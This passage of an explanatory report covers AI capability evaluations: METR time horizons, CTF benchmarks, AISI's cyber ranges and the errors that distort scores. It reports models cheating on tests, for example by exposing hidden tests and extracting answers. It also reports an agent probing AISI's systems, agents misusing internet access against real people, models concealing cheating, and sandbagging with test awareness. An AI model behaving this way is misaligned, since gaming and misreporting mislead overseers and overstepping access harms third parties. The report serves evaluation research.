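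The interval is also lopsided, with a lower end 2.3 times shorter than the estimate and an upper end 5.5 times longer. Some of the random redraws used to compute the interval leave out most of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed. With so few of those failures left, the fitted curve stays high even for long tasks, and the horizon comes out at several working days.

Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally and finds the results on individual tasks more informative. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of those reliably. It never solved the other five, so the suite has little room left to measure further gains.

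Kwa sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best, even though the estimates for both models share many of the same errors.

For several months METR had no good replacement. Its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published horizon, though METR gives limited staff time as the general reason for such gaps. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, it judged the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks" without relying mainly on a horizon. The evidence was thinner and less independent than a thousand scored runs, because it came mostly from one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and from Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR signed off.

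### Why METR can't simply add longer tasks

Building tasks and timing people on them were already the most expensive parts of the original study, and Kwa says the team did as little of both as it could while still getting a solid result.

As a rough calculation, suppose METR wanted 30 new tasks of 40 hours each, with three successful human attempts at every task. If half of all attempts failed, and the failures took as long as the successes, METR would have to pay for 7,200 hours of skilled work, nearly three times the total for the original study. Tasks of 200 hours would require 36,000 hours, or about 18 years of one person's work.

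Timing people on long tasks is also slow. One person needs five weeks to finish a 200-hour task, and at a doubling time of 4.3 months, the longest horizon grows by about a fifth over those weeks.

METR can save the money by estimating task lengths, as it already does for most of its longest tasks. Tom Cunningham, another METR researcher, has pointed out that if these estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

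"The time one person needs" also means less as tasks get longer, a problem that more money would not solve. In Cotra's examples, several people can't share the work of fixing one failing test, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A simple browser game, about a day's work, can be split up, but its parts keep affecting one another. A month-long project is fairly easy to divide, and a project of several years nearly always has to be divided. A long software project may therefore be more like many tasks of a few weeks each than one very long task.

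If that were completely true, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some copies dividing up the work and others carrying it out. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. A colleague has proposed measuring the calendar time a large team would need, which would count only the part of a job that people can't divide among themselves.

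Kwa also points out that a three-year horizon could mean either that an agent can replace someone on a three-year project while a manager gives the usual feedback, or that it can do the job with no feedback. METR's suite has no tasks in which the agent talks with a person over many turns, so researchers can't use its data to tell which meaning applies.

An agent's time horizon also depends partly on how much the instructions leave it to work out. By early 2026, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and had moved a large game to a new platform. These jobs would take people weeks or months, though the agents' results were imperfect. Cotra estimates that agents' horizon on such precisely specified software was already more than 100 hours, when the best model's horizon on METR's suite was about 12 hours.

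### The November 2026 update

To address the ceiling, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) on 20 November 2026, using a new task suite called TH2. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), TH2 adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

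Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. METR has therefore extended the range of time horizons it can measure partly by accepting less certain task lengths. It had little choice, because timing people for weeks is expensive, but time horizons of working weeks now depend more on expert opinion than the early ones of minutes did.

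Kinniment and colleagues find that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 4.9 months), which is about tenfold growth a year. The ends of the interval correspond to 5 times and 50 times a year. Because the interval includes the earlier figure of 4.3 months, the update is good evidence that fast growth has continued but weak evidence that it has sped up again. Newsroom America and Faisal both describe the original plot as showing a doubling about every four months, but the original figure was seven months, so readers who rely on those reports would miss most of the change since 2025.

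Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours, according to a report in The Information that Faisal cites. That is well within the interval for Opus 4.6 on the old suite, so those two figures alone would not prove that Astra is better than Opus 4.6. The evidence for growth comes from the whole series of models.

Extending the trend gives a horizon of 200 hours in July 2027, whereas the original study's trend reached one working month, 167 hours, in 2030. The new date is uncertain because the doubling time is uncertain. Going from 40 hours to 200 takes 2.3 doublings, or 4.9 months at the fast end of the interval and 11.4 months at the slow end. Starting from November 2026, the horizon would reach 200 hours between April and November 2027, if the trend continues and 40 hours is the right starting point.

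One forecaster's record is a reason for some caution about such dates. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6, she called this forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. The time horizon reported in November, a working week, is at the high end of her first forecast and well short of her second, although the two task suites are not strictly comparable.

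### Tasks that need judgement

Kinniment and colleagues report that the models succeeded less often on the costlier new tasks and showed weaker judgement where feedback was slow or unclear. Choosing a new research direction is one example, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. That delay also makes it hard to train models to do this work.

METR included tasks like these because they are relevant to whether AI can automate AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

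On the first task, Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. The most likely explanation for this apparent contradiction is that the ratings measure the quality of the work, while the staff's verdict was about whether METR would use any of it. Faisal reports both findings and describes the designs as not good enough for METR to use. The higher rating suggests real improvement within a year, but it doesn't show that models can now design useful evaluations.

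METR's researchers are well placed to judge this task because they design evaluations for a living and would benefit from a good design. But their verdict is an opinion about a few designs, and a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be converted into a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has welcomed the more open-ended tests, was not surprised that models fall short on them. OpenAI data published the same week show a similar weakness outside METR's suite, on work that OpenAI's own employees give to its models.

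## How do capture-the-flag tests work, and what came after them?

Evaluators score a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge by whether the solver has the flag, so they don't have to judge the quality of the solution. By 2026 the best models were solving so many of these challenges that evaluators had turned to cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which an attack takes many linked steps.

### How a challenge works

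The flag is too unusual to guess, so submitting it is good evidence of success. It is weaker evidence of skill, because an agent earns the same point if it finds a shortcut the challenge's writers didn't plan or copies a published solution. In July 2026 AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Zhang and colleagues sort the challenges in Cybench into six categories. Cryptography challenges involve flawed encryption, and web security challenges involve flawed websites. In reverse engineering, the solver works out what a program does without its source code. In forensics, the solver reconstructs events from files and records. In exploitation, the solver makes a flawed program do something its developers never intended. The sixth category covers everything else.

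Some evaluators grade a challenge's difficulty by asking experts how much experience a person would need to solve it. Zhang and colleagues instead use first solve time, which is how long the fastest team took. This is more objective than an expert's opinion, but the fastest of many teams, with members working in parallel, will usually be much quicker than one typical professional. An 11-minute challenge in Cybench is therefore probably harder than an 11-minute task in METR's suite, where the length is the average time individuals took.

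### Cybench and ExploitBench

Cybench's 40 challenges come from professional-level contests (HackTheBox, SekaiCTF, Glacier and HKCert), whereas earlier CTF benchmarks drew on high school and university contests. Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution to each challenge, which they run automatically to confirm that the challenge still works. This guards against impossible tasks like those that distorted SWE-bench.

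Cybench tested eight models in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3 Opus solved challenges that had taken the fastest human team up to 11 minutes, and most attempts at challenges in that range succeeded. No model solved a challenge above 11 minutes without help. The hardest challenge had taken the fastest human team 136 times as long, so the benchmark had plenty of room to measure improvement.

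Zhang and colleagues also split each challenge into questions that lead toward the flag, to distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. On the password website described earlier, GPT-4o answered four of the five questions correctly, including the last, which asked for the flag, so the run scored 0.8 on the questions and 1 for reaching the flag with guidance. Guided runs reveal more about weak models, but the agent also learns from the questions what to look for. Scaffolds also affected performance. Web search and a fuller terminal helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet but hurt GPT-4o.

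A newer public test, ExploitBench, uses real flaws instead of planted ones, so it isn't strictly a CTF. According to the security company MindFort, it includes 20 serious vulnerabilities from 13 releases of the Chrome browser, and the agent must build a working exploit for each. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of the same name, released in September 2026, scored 100%. The previous model scored 78.5%, according to the blogger Alex Goryachev.

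noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that the model's score fell from perfect to 39.0% on a version of the test rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The drop may be due to contamination, where models have seen fixes and explanations for the older vulnerabilities in training, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, 39% is the better guide to how the model would do on a newly disclosed vulnerability.

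### AI agents in human contests

A live contest gives an agent new challenges and human opponents. The claim that AI ranks in the top 5% of competitors is based on the best AI entries in AI vs. Humans, a 2025 contest with about 400 teams. In Cyber Apocalypse, a 2025 contest with about 8,000 teams, the best AI entries reached the top 10%.

These percentages depend heavily on who takes part. Open contests attract many beginners, and teams that solve only one or two challenges still count among those the agent has beaten.

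GPT-5 later achieved a more impressive result against stronger opponents, finishing 25th in one of the hardest events of 2025, ahead of 93% of the field. The teams just above and below it ranked third and seventh in the world. Both finished far below their usual standard, as a top team might if only a few of its members took part, so the result doesn't mean GPT-5 is as good as they are. But it does show that a publicly available model could compete with skilled people on problems it had not seen before.

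### AISI's graded tasks

AISI has tested models on its own cyber tasks since 2023. Experts grade the tasks by the experience a person would need, using four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. An apprentice has less than a year of experience, and expert tasks typically require more than ten years.

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best models succeeded at apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time in late 2023, just over 10% in early 2024, and 50% by late 2025. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task.

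Four months after that report, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The 50% and the 73% aren't directly comparable, because some of the apparent jump may come from a larger token budget. For its April 2026 results, AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two easier levels and up to 50 million on the two harder ones. The rise is still striking, because no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025.

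The scaffold also affected AISI's results. In an experiment for the trends report, staff spent two weeks improving one model's instructions and tools, using a separate set of practice tasks. Its success rate on the test tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens an unimproved one needed, so a better scaffold can partly make up for a small token budget.

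In mid-2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models that anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap between open-weight and closed models had been six to ten months. Companies cannot switch off or patch a model that people have downloaded, so the gap roughly indicates how long a new ability remains under its developer's control.

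### How fast has the cyber time horizon grown?

AISI also uses METR's method to estimate time horizons for cyber tasks, but focuses on 80% reliability instead of 50%. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks in its suite of self-contained challenges, and experts estimated how long the rest would take. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes.

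In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months at 80% reliability. The revision raises the time horizon's estimated growth from about 2.8 times a year to about 5.9 times.

The difference may arise partly because the estimates cover different periods. The trends report describes growth since early 2023, while the February estimate covers only models released since late 2024, when companies began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

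Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by so much that AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. AISI's suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest was 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. METR's suite reached its own ceiling in the same month, May 2026.

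AISI notes that METR's results imply a similar doubling time for software tasks, 4.2 months at 80% reliability since late 2024. This is useful support, but the two estimates aren't fully independent because both organizations tested many of the same companies' models and METR's suite includes some cybersecurity tasks.

### What happened when AISI raised the token cap

AISI chose the 2.5-million-token cap to keep results comparable over time. Without it, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. But the cap is low enough to hide much of what these models can do.

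The token cap affects long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each task with the time the task takes a person, using 78 of AISI's CTF tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. Token use rose roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. If a one-hour task needs a million tokens, an eight-hour task would need between 4.3 million (8^0.7) and 8 million. That is well over the cap, so an agent could fail the longer task only because it ran out of tokens.

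Individual tasks vary widely around this pattern, and Mythos Preview solved even AISI's longest tasks within the cap. A model can therefore improve by using fewer tokens as well as by solving harder problems.

Raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the 80% horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The 14-hour figure is very uncertain because it seems to go beyond the data. The longest task in the suite that AISI described in May was 12 hours. The 2-hour figure looks low given Mythos Preview's perfect record on the longest tasks, so it probably comes from another model or a fitted trend.

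The cap also changed how fast progress appeared to be. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. A trend that much steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 (4.7 divided by 1.6). This is only an illustration, because AISI calculated the 60% and the 4.7 months from different sets of models.

Newer models gained more from the extra tokens. AISI explains that, until recently, a larger token budget mostly raised the cost of a test without raising the score. Models lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a failed approach, so they soon stopped making progress. Once models could keep working productively, a token cap that had barely affected older models began to limit the scores of the best ones.

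### From single challenges to whole networks

Even a hard CTF challenge usually tests one skill in a self-contained setting. In a real attack, an intruder has to work across many machines, use what they learned on one to reach the next, and keep going for hours or weeks. Reliability matters much more when a task has many dependent steps. An agent with a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps, and no chance to retry, would complete all of them only about 19% of the time.

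AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones to test this. It simulates an attack on a company network in which the agent has to reach and copy protected data. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones according to McFadyen and colleagues. AISI estimated in its 2026 evaluation of Mythos Preview that a human expert would need 20 hours, but the abstract of its paper on the ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, gives 14 hours.

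The number of completed steps overstates how close an agent is to finishing. The best run in the paper completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps account for only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours a human would need for the whole task. The last ten steps take much longer on average.

With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and in April 2026 became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model could finish with fewer than 30 million tokens, AISI found, so every model would have failed under the cap AISI uses for time horizons.

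A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference could easily be chance.

The later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is stronger evidence of improvement, because the earlier version had failed to finish and the best models in AISI's paper had averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came before the industrial equipment, so its failure was not good evidence that it was weak with that equipment.

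Both ranges are easier than most real targets because the agent starts with access to a small network that nobody is defending and faces no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but that the tests could not establish whether it could attack well-defended ones.

Making tests more realistic also made them more dangerous. AISI had given agents internet access in one cyber evaluation because real attackers have it, and in a few runs the agents used it against real people. AISI reported this in August 2026 and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the new precautions, which include tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring. AISI resumed most testing around 1 October. Limiting internet access makes the tests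 safer, but it may also make agents look less capable than they would be if an attacker used them.

### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Developers planted a weak path for models to find in AISI's earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy. According to the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether models could find a way in themselves.

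The agents had to gain administrator control of the research systems and prove it by retrieving a stored credential, which served the same purpose as a flag. They received no guidance beyond this goal. Nobody could tell beforehand whether the network had an exploitable weakness, so an agent might have failed only because there was nothing to find.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every run that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026).

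| Range | Model | Runs solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Constantin |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | Constantin |
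| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Constantin |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run Constantin mentions, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times AISI's token cap for time horizons.

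AISI also saw agents do things they had not done in its earlier ranges: form hypotheses about the network, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer."

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on this range, which implies with 95% confidence that its true success rate there is at least about 78%. Because every run was against the same network, Zero Energy, the results are good evidence that the model can reliably break into that network, but much weaker evidence about how many other hardened networks it could break into.

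### How far the Zero Energy result reaches

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results measure what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

The network's computers had automated protection, but no person or AI was watching for alerts or responding to incidents. This matters a lot because the median run lasted more than 15 hours, and defenders could have used that time to notice the attack and cut off access. Separate tests by the security company Irregular suggest that hiding from defenders is a relative weakness. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on single challenges in network attack and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52% on evasion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 51% on evasion.

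According to Zorz, an error in the network's setup also gave the agents an advantage AISI hadn't intended: they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the systems outside. The result therefore doesn't cleanly demonstrate an attack from the outside. The agents still had to defeat the internal protections, which GPT-5.6 Sol failed to do in every attempt.

Other details made the network less secure than a real one could be. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections because they didn't work well on the simulated machines. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onward, and those updates might have closed some of the routes the agents used.

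The network was small and ran only on the company's own machines, whereas most organizations rely partly on cloud services. It also had no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that build up in a real company. A large modern company may be harder to attack if it has better monitoring, but its users and old systems can also give an attacker easier ways in. The agents had one narrow goal, so the test did not cover everything an attacker might want to do once inside.

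AISI may also have underestimated the models. It notes that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. It tested what the models can do alone and did not measure how much they would help a human attacker.

Constantin reports that AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. A model meets OpenAI's definition of that level if it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Zero Energy is mostly relevant to the second criterion, and supports the rating to the extent that the simulated network counts as a hardened target.

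Irregular, which used a stricter standard or tougher targets, found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets but could not successfully attack "fully hardened" ones. This doesn't contradict AISI's result, because Zero Energy had no active defenders and some of its protections were off. Two evaluators can use "hardened" for networks of very different difficulty.

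Success rates on Zero Energy separate GPT-5.6 Sol from the two Astra models, but they can no longer separate the Astra models from each other or from anything stronger, so only time and cost still distinguish them. A harder version would need the active defenders that AISI left out, which would also let evaluators measure whether an agent can avoid detection.

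## What can make a score too high or too low?

A confidence interval doesn't account for errors caused by cheating or by too small a token budget. Evaluators have to look for these errors separately, and the corrections can be larger than the gap in scores between one generation of models and the next.

### When the model cheats

Evaluators often call reward hacking "cheating", whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes two forms they found in test records at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In solution contamination, the model finds the answer in a source it shouldn't use, such as an online walkthrough of a CTF challenge. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic check without doing the task, for example by disabling the lines of a test that would report an error.

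CAISI used an AI tool to search its records of past runs for cheating. At least 0.3% of runs on Cybench had succeeded by cheating, and the figures for SWE-bench Verified were similarly small. The figure was 4.8% on CVE-Bench, an internal test in which the agent has to exploit a particular vulnerability in a server. In those runs, the models had crashed the server with a generic attack instead of exploiting that vulnerability.

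An error of 0.3 points on Cybench is negligible next to the test's sampling error of about 15 points. A time horizon can be much more sensitive to errors, as METR (2026) found in June when it ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its version 1.1 suite. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model used code hidden in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

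METR calculated the 50% time horizon under three rules:

| How METR treated the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. That gap is about 4.6 doublings, or some 20 months of progress at the 4.3-month doubling time METR had published in January.

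A model's score can depend on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a group of long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if the cheats count as failures, 50% if the evaluator drops them and 70% if they count as successes. On a benchmark with hundreds of equally weighted tasks, a change like that in one small group would barely move the average. It can have a larger effect on a strong model's time horizon, which depends mostly on the few long tasks in METR's suite.

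METR's usual rule of counting cheating runs as failures is the easiest to justify, because a cheating run gives no evidence that the model can do the work, and someone who had asked for working software would not have received it. The rule may still be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks if it had followed the instructions. It also makes the horizon depend on how well the evaluator detects cheating. METR adds that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so rewording them could change the same model's horizon.

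Leaving out runs where the model cheated is fair only if it cheats as often on tasks it could have solved as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, this rule removes likely failures and makes its time horizon too long. The rule also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

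Counting the cheats as successes is the hardest choice to justify, because extracting an answer from hidden source code takes a different skill from the one the task was written to measure. The 270-hour figure is mainly useful as a warning, because an evaluator who never checked for cheating would have published roughly that number.

METR wrote of the three figures that it did "not consider any of these numbers to represent a robust measurement" of the model's capabilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. If a chart needs a single number, 11.3 hours is the easiest to defend, as a measure of what the model achieved within the rules.

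METR fell back on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge GPT-5.6 Sol. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. This conclusion is plausible, but it relies partly on the developer's own figures, and it can't be used as evidence for the trend because it assumes the trend. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post, although METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result.

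### How evaluators catch it

Asking a model whether it cheated is not enough to detect cheating. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models did not reliably admit to cheating on CTF-style tasks, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Reading the model's written reasoning is not enough either. The reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and in some runs the model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

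To check for cheating, AISI has a second model read the full record of each run, and staff also review transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result. All five models it tested for cheating attempted it, and GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The measured rates are minimums because the second model misses some attempts. AISI knows of no cheating that has inflated its published results, but its reviewers can rule out only the kinds they recognize.

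One of AISI's tasks was impossible because staff had set it up wrongly. The model persisted, running code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. The audits of coding benchmarks found many faulty tasks. Such tasks can lower scores, but they may also give a model a reason to look for another way to pass.

It isn't clear whether stronger models cheat more. AISI saw no clear trend with capability and thinks the details of a model's training matter more. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks. More capable models generally cheated more on these versions. Both findings could be right, because a strong model has more occasion to cheat on an impossible test than on an ordinary one it can solve honestly.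 AISI also tested only five models, which is too few to reveal a weak trend if the companies train their models differently.

Hamin and Edelman recommend closing loopholes in the tasks, stating the rules clearly in the prompt, and agreeing for each benchmark on what agents may use. That agreement matters for comparing scores, because an agent that looks up a walkthrough can score higher with an evaluator that allows web searches than with one that blocks them, even though its security skills are the same.

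### Tokens, attempts and scaffolds

Cheating usually makes a score too high, while a tight token budget makes it too low. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI measured the effect of the budget by giving six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than most evaluators allow and letting each one submit up to 999 answers in a single run. For every run, they recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first gave a correct answer. One long run therefore shows what the result would have been at any smaller budget, which let the researchers plot scores against tokens.

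They also split the same total budget across ten shorter, independent runs and gave credit if any run succeeded. The table shows the average gain from each change, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Larger token budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmitting | Gain from ten short runs instead of one long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
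| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |

The gains in the table overlap, so they can't be added together. The token figures also aren't a fair comparison between subjects, because the usual token budget for SWE-bench Pro was already 16 times the one for FrontierMath. They do show that the usual budget made scores too low on FrontierMath but had little such effect on SWE-bench Pro.

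Ten short runs help most on questions that a model can answer quickly. On tasks that require a long series of steps, each run needs enough tokens to make progress. Three of the newer models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run.

On AISI's CTF challenges, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Their scores at that limit are lower bounds, because some of the failed attempts would have succeeded with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues used only one fairly simple scaffold, so even the highest scores they measured may be too low.

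A run that reaches its token limit wasn't necessarily close to success. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that ran out of tokens whenever it failed a Cybench challenge, but a much larger token limit would have barely helped. The model was apparently using tokens without making progress. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) finds that Cybench scores rise with spending, though very unevenly. On BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest but cost less to run than some other models.

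A published score can also be too high for a reader who can't check every answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in each run, instead of accepting a correct one at any point, scores fell on most of the benchmarks, though not on SWE-bench Pro, where models that found a correct fix kept it. The same score can therefore understate what a well-funded expert could get from a model and overstate what an ordinary user would get.

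Token budgets also affect measured trends. Newer models in the study solved tasks that older ones never had, and solved them more consistently, but they did not always use fewer tokens. Keeping an old token limit can therefore hide some of the progress, as AISI's cap did for cyber time horizons. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve and comparing generations of models at the same budgets across a wide range.

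### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a more serious problem for tests of behavior than for tests of ability. A test of whether a model deceives its users will mislead evaluators if the model behaves well only because it has detected the test. Mathematics, CTF and coding tests are meant to measure the model's best performance, so it does no harm if the model recognizes the test, as it easily can when asked to find a hidden flag.

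A model that recognizes it is being tested may use that knowledge to cheat, which raises its score, or may sandbag, deliberately doing worse than it can, which lowers it, according to *EvalDetectBench* (2026). A developer or government that relied on a sandbagged score would underestimate the model's capabilities.

There is good evidence that models recognize tests. *EvalDetectBench* lists earlier cases, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which spontaneously reasoned about being in an alignment evaluation. OpenAI's o3 began reasoning about how it was being assessed after training aimed only at improving its abilities. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment.

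The evidence that sandbagging has lowered real scores is much weaker. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which frontier models underperformed on chosen subjects when researchers told them to, and others in which some models did so without being told. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, looked for sandbagging in GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast reports that the model tried to game one of the assessments, but in about 70% of the samples where it tried, it was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring, so its strategy didn't work. This is evidence of a tendency, but it doesn't show how many points any benchmark score has lost.

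Apollo also found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did, according to Transformer. The model may have recognized fewer tests, or it may have learned not to say when it recognizes one. Forkast concludes the second, but a count of mentions isn't enough to establish it.

Sandbagging is also hard to detect. Psychologists who suspect a patient of faking memory loss use multiple-choice questions. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing will get about 25 right, and very rarely fewer than 15. A patient who gets only 5 right must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* tried this test on small language models instructed to underperform, but the models tended to favor certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A model that always picks option B will score near chance, just like a model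 that doesn't know the answers.

The method wouldn't work for the tests in this field anyway, because someone guessing at an olympiad proof, a flag or a software repair will score about zero, and no score can be lower than that.

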